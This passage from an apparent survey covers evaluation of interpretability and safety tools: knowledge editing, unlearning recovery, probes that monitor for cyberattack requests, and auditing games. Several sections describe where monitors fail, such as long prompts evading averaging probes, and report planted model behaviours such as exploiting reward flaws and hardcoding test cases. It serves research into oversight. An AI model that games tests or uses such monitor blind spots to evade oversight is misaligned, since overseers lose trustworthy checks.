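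Tracing finds where a model carries a fact, but an edit at a different layer can override that fact because each layer adds its output to a running total. Suppose layer 17 gives "Seattle" a lead of 4 points over "Paris". An edit at layer 6 that adds 8 points to "Paris" can outweigh that lead without removing it. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to do so. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the fact was stored, although many studies had used edits to confirm claims about location. For the same reason, a circuit with high faithfulness may not be the best place to intervene.

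*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing and editing layer by layer in two models that don't generate text strictly from left to right. The correlation was 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in the other. Meng and colleagues also found agreement across layers, but such agreement doesn't show that tracing can pick the right layer for a particular fact.

Other ways of locating a mechanism may be more useful, particularly for limiting damage. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) edited facts about athletes in components chosen by different methods. Editing the components chosen by causal tracing cut accuracy on the original facts to 0%, but only editing the components that researchers had identified by hand minimised the loss of other abilities. Measuring efficacy alone would have made causal tracing look best and missed the benefit of locating the mechanism well.

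### Measuring what a model has forgotten

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, without retraining the model from scratch. Researchers need at least two measurements:

forgetting = accuracy on the targeted questions before − accuracy after

retention = accuracy on other questions after / accuracy before

Suppose a model scores 70% on questions about dangerous biology and 80% on all other questions. One unlearning method lowers these scores to 30% and 79%, and another lowers them to 26% and 50%. The second method reduces the dangerous biology score slightly more but badly damages the model's other abilities. To compare methods fairly, researchers can set a minimum score on the other questions and then see which method lowers the dangerous biology score most, as the unlearning test in SAEBench does. The other questions should include closely related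 topics, such as harmless biology, for the same reason that a factual edit needs testing on similar subjects.

A fall in accuracy from 70% to 30% still doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because the model may have learned to avoid certain answers while its weights still contain them. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tests for this by splitting the targeted facts into two groups, chosen so that facts in one group can't be inferred from the other. The unlearned model is fine-tuned on one group and tested on the other. If accuracy on the untrained group recovers, the model must have kept those facts, because the fine-tuning did not supply them. With the unlearning methods tested, this recovered 88% of the original accuracy for knowledge from the model's initial training, which would take the model in the example above from 30%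 back to about 62%.

Some researchers test unlearning by fine-tuning a model on new facts and then trying to remove them. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that this can make unlearning look more robust than it is for knowledge the model acquired in its initial training.

Knowledge can also resurface without retraining. In the athlete experiments, the forgetting was often only partial when the researchers switched to multiple-choice questions. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) describes models that reconstruct a deleted fact by reasoning from related ones. *K-Bench* (2026) notes that methods that change weights are evaluated on the assumption that a question-and-answer test is enough to reveal leftover knowledge, while methods that intervene as the model runs may suppress an answer but leave the underlying representation intact. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, reports a move from simple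 deletion scores towards tests of privacy leakage, robustness to attack and effects on unrelated abilities.

How much hidden knowledge matters depends on what access people have to the model. If users can only send it questions, suppression may be enough, provided it holds when they reword their questions or try hard to get round it. If anyone can download the weights, they can run Deeb and Roger's procedure themselves. That procedure can show that knowledge remains, but failing to recover knowledge does not prove it is gone, since a different attack might succeed.

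## Detecting known problems and finding unknown ones

A search for flaws in a model, like an attempt to recover deleted knowledge, can find nothing even when there is something to find. How serious this is depends on whether the searchers know what they are looking for. Detection of a known problem can be scored directly with the usual metrics for classifiers. For example, a company that wants to spot requests for help with cyberattacks can collect examples, train a probe on them and count its mistakes. In discovery, a developer checks whether a new model has some harmful habit that nobody has thought of, so there are no examples to collect. The developer also can't compute recall, because nobody has a list of the model's flaws.

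### False alarms when the target is rare

Suppose a probe with 95% recall monitors 1,000,000 chatbot conversations, 100 of which are harmful. It catches 95 of the harmful ones, but the number of harmless conversations it flags depends on its false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
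| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

At a rate of 1%, staff would read about 106 flagged conversations for each harmful one they found, compared with about two at 0.01%.

AUC hardly changes between the top and bottom rows. If each probe's ROC curve consists of two straight lines that meet at the point in the table, the AUC is 0.970 for the probe with 10,000 false alarms and 0.975 for the one with 100. False-positive rates below 1% take up a hundredth of the plot's width, so the curve's shape there can change the AUC by at most 0.01. A monitor could have an AUC of 0.99 and still catch no harmful conversations until it flags 1% of harmless ones. Another monitor might score half of the harmful conversations above every harmless one and rank the other half at random. Its AUC would be only 0.75, but it could find 50 harmful conversations with no false alarms.

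Recall at a fixed false-positive rate avoids this problem. Researchers decide how many false alarms they can tolerate, set the threshold to match, and report recall at that threshold. If the company's staff can read about 200 of the million conversations, the false-positive rate to use is 0.01%.

Measuring recall at such a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of harmless text. In a test with 1,000 harmless conversations, one false alarm is a rate of 0.1%. Even if a probe raised no false alarms, researchers would need about 30,000 harmless conversations to be 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate was below 0.01%.

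### Probes on unfamiliar data

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations, such as those about medical treatment or investments, in which a language model's output could have serious consequences. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, and the researchers tested the probes on six datasets from other sources, including medical records and conversations about mental health.

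The best probes had an average AUC above 0.91 on this unfamiliar data. At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, the best probe found only 43% of the high-stakes texts, while the best language model used as a monitor found 55%. The ranking also changed with the metric: a smaller language model, Llama-3.1-8B, prompted to classify the texts, had a lower AUC than the probes but a higher recall at the 1% false-positive rate. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone where false alarms directly affect users.

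The probes reuse activations that the model already computes to answer the user, so they add only about a millionth of the computation that the larger language-model monitors need. This makes them attractive as a first filter. At false-positive rates of 20–40% they catch a much larger share of the high-stakes texts, and a language-model monitor can then examine what they flag.

High-stakes texts made up half of each test set, so precision would be lower wherever they are rarer. The test sets were probably also easier than real traffic, because the researchers used GPT-4o to label the texts and discarded those it labeled ambiguous. Together, the test sets contain only about 3,230 low-stakes texts, too few to measure a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

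Some of the errors came from single words. A probe flagged a harmless question from someone who had gone out through an emergency exit to collect a food delivery, and stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency". Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved its performance significantly. But developers can only do this if they already know what to label, and McKenzie and colleagues warn of blind spots if developers overlook an important concept.

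Deception is harder to define than high stakes. McKenzie and colleagues cite Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) as showing that linear probes can reliably detect it across diverse datasets. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) retested several of those probes for failures on role-play and reliance on spurious cues. One probe's scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.94 over five test conditions. Another's, built by contrasting the model's activations on "Yes" and "No" as answers to "Are you being deceptive?", ranged from 0 to 0.96. When scores vary this much, their average is a poor guide to how the probe would do in a new setting. Part of the difficulty is that a model playing a character may say false things without deceiving anyone, and a probe trained on false statements may respond to these as well as to deception.

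### A monitor for Gemini

Google DeepMind has used probes to monitor its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind that deployment, which concerns requests for help with cyberattacks. Such requests closely resemble legitimate questions about computer security, so the researchers measured false alarms separately on ordinary prompts and on harmless security questions. They also tested very long prompts, made by surrounding a request with computer code. Most of the probes were trained only on short prompts.

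The table gives results for some of the classifiers. The weighted error combines these error rates with those from the study's other test sets.

| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.04% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 2.38% |
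| Rolling-window probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 3.71% |
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.18% |
| Maximum-score probe | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 38.14% |

The linear probe finds most short attacks and almost no long ones because it averages its score over all the tokens. Suppose the 100 tokens of a harmful request score 10 each and the 99,900 tokens of code around it score −1. The average is about −0.99, so the request barely affects it. The maximum-score probe uses only its highest-scoring tokens, so it catches the request however much code surrounds it. But a long prompt is also more likely to contain a harmless token with a high score, and this probe flags 82% of ordinary long prompts. The rolling-window probe,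 which Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments, takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens. It does nearly as well as the attention probe trained on long prompts, and training on long prompts cost 22 times as much.

To compare classifiers by one number, the researchers weighted each false-positive rate on ordinary prompts by 50, each rate of missed attacks by 5, and each false-positive rate on harmless security questions by 2. These weights make sense for a company whose users are nearly all harmless. They also place the ordinary attention probe ahead of Flash-Lite, although the probe misses 88% of long attacks and Flash-Lite misses 55%. This number would therefore be a poor guide for a company that expected attackers to use long prompts. No classifier was best on every test set.

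Even the selected probe would produce mostly false alarms if used alone. In the example with a million conversations, at its error rates on short prompts, it would flag about 91 harmful conversations and 7,000 harmless ones, a precision of 1.3%. Kramár and colleagues therefore combine the probe with a language model. The probe classifies prompts when its score is very high or very low and passes the rest to the language model. When it passed 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, though the margins of error are wide. The probe alone costs over 10,000 times less than the language models.

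A second stage can greatly raise precision if its mistakes differ from the first stage's. If a second monitor with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate checked the 10,094 conversations flagged in the first row of the earlier table, about 90 harmful and 100 harmless ones would remain flagged, raising precision from 0.9% to 47%. This assumes that the two monitors err independently. A probe and a language model may well misclassify the same security question, although McKenzie and colleagues found that the two make different types of error.

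### The same flaw, known and unknown

When nobody has named the target, researchers can plant a flaw, hide it from the people doing the search and see whether they find it. The main score is then

success rate = (searches that identify the planted flaw) / (all searches)

and the value of a tool is the difference between the success rates with and without it. This is recall for the flaws that the test-makers planted, and it leaves out any others the model may have.

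Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined how much it helps to know the flaw in advance. In one experiment they trained a network to estimate the age of children's bones from X-rays of their hands. They stamped a hospital's tag on every X-ray from the youngest group, so the network learned to rely on the tag. They also trained a normal network that did not rely on it. Then they compared heat maps using a measure of visual similarity on which 1 means identical:

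known signal = similarity of the flawed network's map for a tagged X-ray to a map of the tag alone

cause for concern = similarity of the two networks' maps for an untagged X-ray

false alarm = similarity of the two networks' maps for a tagged X-ray

A high value is good only on the known-signal measure. If the two networks have similar maps for untagged X-rays, someone who has never seen the tag can't tell from the maps that anything is wrong. Similar maps for tagged X-rays will make the normal network seem to depend on the tag too.

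| Method | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

Guided backpropagation is the best of the four methods at confirming a known flaw and the worst on the other two measures. The gradient scores 0.37, within the 0.2–0.4 range that Adebayo and colleagues treat as weak similarity. This may not mean that the gradient can reveal a flaw, since two sound networks might also produce rather different maps. A developer with only one network also has nothing to compare it with.

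The study's experiment with 200 people is more direct evidence. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some saw only its predictions, and others also saw one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad maps, a ranking of the training images that most influenced the prediction, or scores from TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a user-specified concept. When participants had not been told about possible spurious signals, the median rating for flawed classifiers was 4 with predictions alone and 3 with any of the explanations, so explanations made people less confident but did not lead them to reject the classifiers. People who saw the ranking of training images also gave normal classifiers a 3, so some of the lost confidence was not specific to flawed classifiers. When the researchers told participants about possible signals,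 only those with TCAV scores rejected the flawed classifiers, with a median rating of 2.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes how general this negative result is. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on unknown spurious signals and argues that some may be effective. Both works agree that a test with known signals cannot settle whether explanations are effective on unknown ones.

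### Hidden triggers in an image classifier

A trojan is a planted association between a trigger and a wrong output. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in a network that classifies photographs. Four triggers were small pictures pasted into the photograph, such as a smiley face that made the network output "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as the texture of jelly beans. The other four were ordinary objects in the photograph, such as a fork that made the network output "cicada".

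Ordinary test photographs expose a trojan only if they contain the trigger. Casper and colleagues therefore tested nine methods that generate or assemble images to produce a chosen output, hoping that the images for "cicada" would look like forks. For each method, 100 people looked at the images and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No method led people to the right answer more than half the time on average, and none worked for the visual styles. People who saw the images from all nine methods did best overall, though not by a statistically significant margin.

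The researchers also tested 16 feature attribution methods on an easier task. They used photographs that already contained a pasted trigger and checked whether the heat maps highlighted it. Most methods struggled to beat an edge detector.

Picking a trigger from eight options is much easier than thinking of it unaided. Casper and colleagues add that planted associations tend to be unusually strong, so real bugs may be harder to find than trojans. Because their test covers only 12 trojans, they don't regard failing it as strong evidence that a method is useless.

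### Auditing language models

In an auditing game, investigators receive a language model with a hidden flaw and try to identify it. Marks and colleagues (2025) ran one with four human teams, three of which discovered the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that rewarded it during training. The teams could use several techniques, including SAEs, so the result doesn't show how much any one tool contributed. Four teams are also a small sample, and people who have learned the answer can't play again.

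*AuditBench* replaces the people with a software agent, so researchers can repeat the game as often as they like. Its 14 hidden behaviours include flattery, made-up citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. The agent, which runs on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, questions the target model, uses whatever extra tool the researchers provide, and names up to ten suspected behaviours. A separate model judges whether any of them is right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each of the 56 models with each set of tools.

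| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, in which the target continues a text outside the chat format | about 35% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling (the target writes the user's next message), with the same help | 53.2% |
| Prefilling (the agent's side writes the start of the target's answer), with the same help | 51.6% |
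| Conversation summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. Tools that use its activations helped on some targets. Five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from demonstrations and received the same training against confessing. With the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. A benchmark with only the first type of model would have made interpretability tools look much better.

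The best tool also depends on the flaw. The agent identified a model's excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs without extra tools, but in only 37 with Petri's summaries. For a model that defers to users even when they are wrong, the summaries raised the number of successful runs from 17 to 41.

The benchmark doesn't measure precision alongside these success rates. One correct answer among ten counts as a success, even though a developer would have to investigate all ten. The underlying model may also have had odd behaviours before the researchers planted any, and an agent that reported one of those would get no credit for a real discovery.

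### When good evidence doesn't help

A tool can produce the right evidence without improving the investigation. *AuditBench* gives three reasons. The simplest is that the agent often doesn't use the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. The second model that writes prompts helps largely by doing this prompting for the agent.

Tools can also do harm by distracting the agent from a better line of inquiry, even if their output is accurate on average. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating these faults. With Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the target about a third as often as without them.

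The remaining problem is turning evidence into a hypothesis. One target model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. SAEs found clearly relevant features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. A test of whether the SAE's output was relevant would have counted this as a success.

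SAEs did help with a model that was sceptical of laws regulating AI. For one version of the model, they raised the number of successful runs out of 16 from 1 with chat alone to 8, because features for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about policy. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, reached 14, and two of the tools that don't use the model's internals reached 15, so SAEs would not have been the best choice here.

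More capable investigators may make better use of the same evidence, so part of this gap may reflect the agent more than the tools.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Researchers usually plant a flaw by giving a finished model a short, concentrated course of extra training, which can leave traces that natural flaws lack. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the training method matters. They built 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines when the subject is military. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

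Even so, the tools found the quirk much more easily in some models than in others. It was often harder to find when the researchers had mixed it into the data for one of the model's normal training stages, which is closer to how a natural flaw might arise. It was generally much harder to find in models that had learned it by imitating another quirky model's answers. The other training methods did not rank consistently across quirks, tools and models. The models had only about one billion parameters, so the size of these effects may differ in larger ones.

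*How to train your model organism* (2026) tries to make planted flaws more realistic by checking models on several criteria besides the target behaviour. These criteria correlated with how easy the models were to audit. The paper acknowledges that the correlation may not be causal, and that researchers who optimise for the criteria could satisfy them without making the flaws more realistic.

Researchers can also study behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search responses to real users' prompts for anything unexpected, then edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were called "max" and "min", but the code did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. When the investigating model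 renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

The researchers used such experiments to test interpretability tools. They gave a second language model the original conversation and a claim that a certain edit would change the behaviour, and asked it to estimate the probability that the claim was true. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it had changed it by at most 15. Some predictors could also use activation oracles, SAEs or natural-language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. None of these tools improved the predictions for either target model or any of the three predictor families.

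All three kinds of tool had helped in auditing games. Karvonen and colleagues think the difference is that a planted quirk often shows up in the activations as something out of place. If a model has a secret word, for example, an investigator can look for concepts that are active but absent from the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour, such as the parameter names, is usually already in the prompt. A tool that reports "parameter names" and "wrong range" adds nothing unless it also shows that one causes the other. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly stated such a connection for only 0.6% of the claims that turned out to be true.

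This test has its own limits. It excludes steering and patching, because a predictor could use them to come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result. It covers only behaviours whose causes people can test by editing a prompt, where interpretability tools are least needed. It also provides the hypothesis, whereas supporters of these tools often say the tools' strength is in suggesting one. Karvonen and colleagues reply that in four published cases where a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour, the language model Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases are too few to settle the question, particularly as the investigators who first faced these behaviours may not have thought of the causes.

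The uncertainty about natural flaws matters most when an audit finds nothing. Suppose a developer thinks a model has a 20% chance of having a certain type of hidden flaw, and suppose the audit never reports a flaw that isn't there. If audits find such flaws 58% of the time, the best rate in *AuditBench*, a clean report lowers the chance to about 10%. If they find them 22% of the time, the average across tools on that benchmark's hardest models, it lowers the chance only to 16%. Nobody knows how often audits find natural flaws.

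## Helping people predict a model and decide when to trust it

An audit looks for flaws in a whole model, but a radiologist who receives a suggested diagnosis for one X-ray only has to decide whether to accept it. An explanation might help her judge that suggestion or predict what the model will do with the next X-ray. Researchers test explanations for both uses with human participants.

### What the studies measure

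Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output:

simulatability = (outputs predicted correctly) / (outputs the person tried to predict)

Simulatability is how accurately a person can predict a model's outputs. The person has to predict the model's mistakes too, so knowing the right answers is not enough. Researchers measure the effect of explanations by comparing simulatability with and without them.

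Joint accuracy is the share of correct final decisions when a person decides with the model's advice. Researchers compare it with the accuracy of the person alone and of the model alone. A separate group should see the advice without explanations, because the advice alone may improve accuracy.

Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, so it needs two rates:

acceptance of right advice = (right advice accepted) / (all right advice)

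rejection of wrong advice = (wrong advice rejected) / (all wrong advice)

Many studies also record how long people take and ask them how useful or convincing they found the explanations.

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. One group of people sees only its answers, and another also sees explanations.

| | Advice only | Advice with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 72 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
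| Wrong advice accepted | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Agreement with the model | 80% | 88% |
| Joint accuracy | 84% | 84% |

People with explanations trust the model more, but their decisions are no better. They accept four more pieces of right advice and four more pieces of wrong advice, and the two changes cancel out. In general,

change in joint accuracy = a × (rise in acceptance of right advice) − (1 − a) × (rise in acceptance of wrong advice)

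where a is the model's accuracy. Here that is 0.8 × 5 points − 0.2 × 20 points, or zero. If the model were right 95% of the time, the same explanations would raise joint accuracy by 3.75 points. If it were right 60% of the time, they would lower it by 5. An experiment with a very accurate model can therefore make explanations look helpful when all they do is make people more agreeable.

### Predicting the model's output

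In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested simulatability with 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned over $50,000.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new inputs again. They never saw explanations of the new inputs, because these can reveal the answer, as LIME's do by including a predicted probability. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, the model's prediction and an edited version of the input. They predicted the output for the edited version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. The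 researchers balanced right and wrong predictions so that nobody could succeed by guessing the true label.

The study compared LIME with four other methods. Anchor gives a rule under which the prediction rarely changes, Prototype shows a similar known example, Decision Boundary shows edits that would flip the prediction, and Composite combines LIME with these three. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, grouped first by type of data and then by type of test. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

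| Method | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3* | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5* |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes are statistically significant, and about one would be significant by chance even if no method worked. The margins of error are 8 to 13 points, so the study could easily have missed modest benefits.

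Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. Composite had some of the highest ratings but no clear effect on how accurately participants predicted the model's output. In the counterfactual test, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that participants predicted more accurately when they had rated the explanation highly.

### Computed scores and practical usefulness

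Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a much larger test of heat maps with 1,150 people recruited online. They gave each method to a separate group, because people who see the same examples first without and then with explanations may improve through practice. Participants studied five images with the model's predictions and predicted its output for seven new ones, without heat maps, then did this twice more with further images. For each session the researchers computed

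utility = (accuracy after training with explanations) / (accuracy after training without them)

and combined the sessions into one score. After the third session, people trained with Grad-CAM predicted a husky-or-wolf classifier correctly 84.1% of the time, against 62.9% for people trained without explanations, a utility of 1.34.

The husky-or-wolf classifier relied on backgrounds such as snow. A second model sorted leaves from two plant families that laypeople find hard to tell apart. A third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. One group saw a control map that did not depend on the model. Occlusion covers parts of the image and measures how the output changes. Asterisks again mark significant improvements.

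| Heat map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The plain gradient was among the worst methods for the huskies and among the best for the leaves. Nothing helped with the foxes.

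Colin and colleagues then compared utility with deletion, a computed metric based on removing the highest-ranked pixels first. Deletion scores predicted utility poorly, and the relationship may have been negative. Some of the methods that helped people least had some of the best deletion scores. The comparison covered only six methods and three tasks, so the strength of the relationship is uncertain. Deletion is also an unreliable measure of faithfulness, so the result doesn't show that unfaithful explanations are as useful as faithful ones.

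The visual similarity of the highlighted regions in the two classes was a better predictor. A heat map can show that a model uses a fox's ears, but not whether it responds to their length, shape or colour. If that is the problem, more accurate heat maps might not help with the foxes at all.

### Understanding a model and catching its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people who can predict a model also know when to overrule it. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its formula or didn't. The researchers chose apartments for which the two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded predictions, so in nearly all comparisons only the presentation differed.

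For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price:

simulation error = |model's prediction − participant's guess of it|

deviation = |model's prediction − participant's own estimate of the price|

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature model's formula had the lowest simulation error. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its formula. Following it more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments.

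The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the formula stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who didn't. The same thing happened in a repeat of the experiment with prices a tenth as high.

The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms. In the fourth experiment, the difference between the groups essentially disappeared when text pointed out unusual apartments. In the third, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with the formula then corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. A change in procedure can therefore matter as much as the explanation.

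The third experiment also used a measure that separates people who take advice from people who happened to agree already:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.1 million has given the prediction a weight of 0.25. People did not give meaningfully more weight to predictions from the two-feature model with its formula than to those from the eight-feature model without one.

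*Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Rosenfeld, 2021) proposes scoring explanations partly by the number of features they use, with fewer being better. The apartment experiments support this score as a measure of simulatability when people can see the formula, but not as a measure of whether people will follow good advice or notice bad advice.

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca and colleagues (2020) found that neither simplified tasks, such as guessing the model's output, nor people's ratings predicted results on the real decision task.

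### Accepting right and wrong advice

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed eight earlier studies in which explanations had improved people's decisions. In all eight, the model alone would have done better than the person and model together. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with help, while the model scored 87.0%. Anything that made people agree more with such a model could have raised their accuracy.

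The researchers therefore chose questions on which people and the model were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged beer reviews, judged book reviews or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the model's answer and its confidence, and others also saw explanations. On the reviews, participants earned a bonus for accuracy above 90%. The model was right 84% of the time, so they couldn't earn the bonus by always following it.

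On the beer reviews, people scored 82% on their own and 89% when they saw the model's answer and confidence, which was also better than the model alone. When they also saw highlights on the words that most influenced the answer, they scored 88%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Adding explanations did not significantly improve scores in the other two tasks either.

The average hides a pattern like the one in the invented example. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people found the model's mistakes on book reviews obvious and may have learned to rely on it less.

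They also showed people arguments for both answers when the model was unsure. This made people less likely to agree with uncertain advice, but it didn't significantly improve their decisions, since doubting an answer doesn't tell people which one is right. Still, when an expert wrote these explanations for the beer reviews, 70% of participants called the model's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

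*HIVE*, by Kim, Meister and colleagues, tested explanations of image classifiers with 950 people in 19 studies. In one task, participants saw a model's classification of a bird with an explanation and judged whether the classification was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species and tried to pick the right one, so guessing would give 25%. The methods tested were Grad-CAM, BagNet, which adds up evidence from small regions, and ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which match parts of the photograph to patches from training images. The last column covers only photographs that the model classified correctly.

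| Method | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right species picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

Grad-CAM did best when people could compare four maps, but with a single map people believed wrong predictions almost as often as right ones. Even the four maps were little use for catching mistakes, since people picked the right species only 26.4% of the time when the model was wrong. Kim and colleagues had no group that judged predictions without explanations, so the study doesn't show how much of the misplaced trust came from the explanations.

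The studies also differed in length, averaging 6.9 minutes for Grad-CAM and 13.6 for ProtoPNet. Participants rated their understanding of the methods as fair to good, but lowered their ratings after seeing how they had done. They would still switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate, with the larger margin for high-risk uses.

Most of these participants were laypeople with little at stake. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, describe a 2022 study by Amarasinghe and colleagues with professional fraud analysts reviewing online purchases. It measured decisions by the money they lost:

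percent dollar regret = 1 − (revenue realised) / (revenue with perfect decisions)

The analysts lost 9.2% when they saw only the model's score, 9.7% when they also saw explanations from TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP), and 11.6% when the explanations came from LIME. The differences were not significant, so there was no clear evidence that explanations helped professionals either.

### Training an algorithm in the user's place

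Experiments with people usually cover only a few methods. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposes screening methods with an algorithm first. The researcher turns the user's question into a dataset, in which each entry contains what a participant would see and the correct answer. The researcher then trains a separate algorithm for each explanation method and measures its accuracy on new entries. If an algorithm can't learn to answer the question from an explanation, people probably can't either.

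The table compares algorithms with people on two questions, and 20 people saw each type of explanation. One question was whether a model's output would rise if a certain feature increased. The other was whether someone had damaged the training data by replacing missing ages with the average age. A GAM is a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, so people can inspect the curves.

| Explanation | Effect of a feature: algorithm | People | Damaged data: algorithm | People |
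|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

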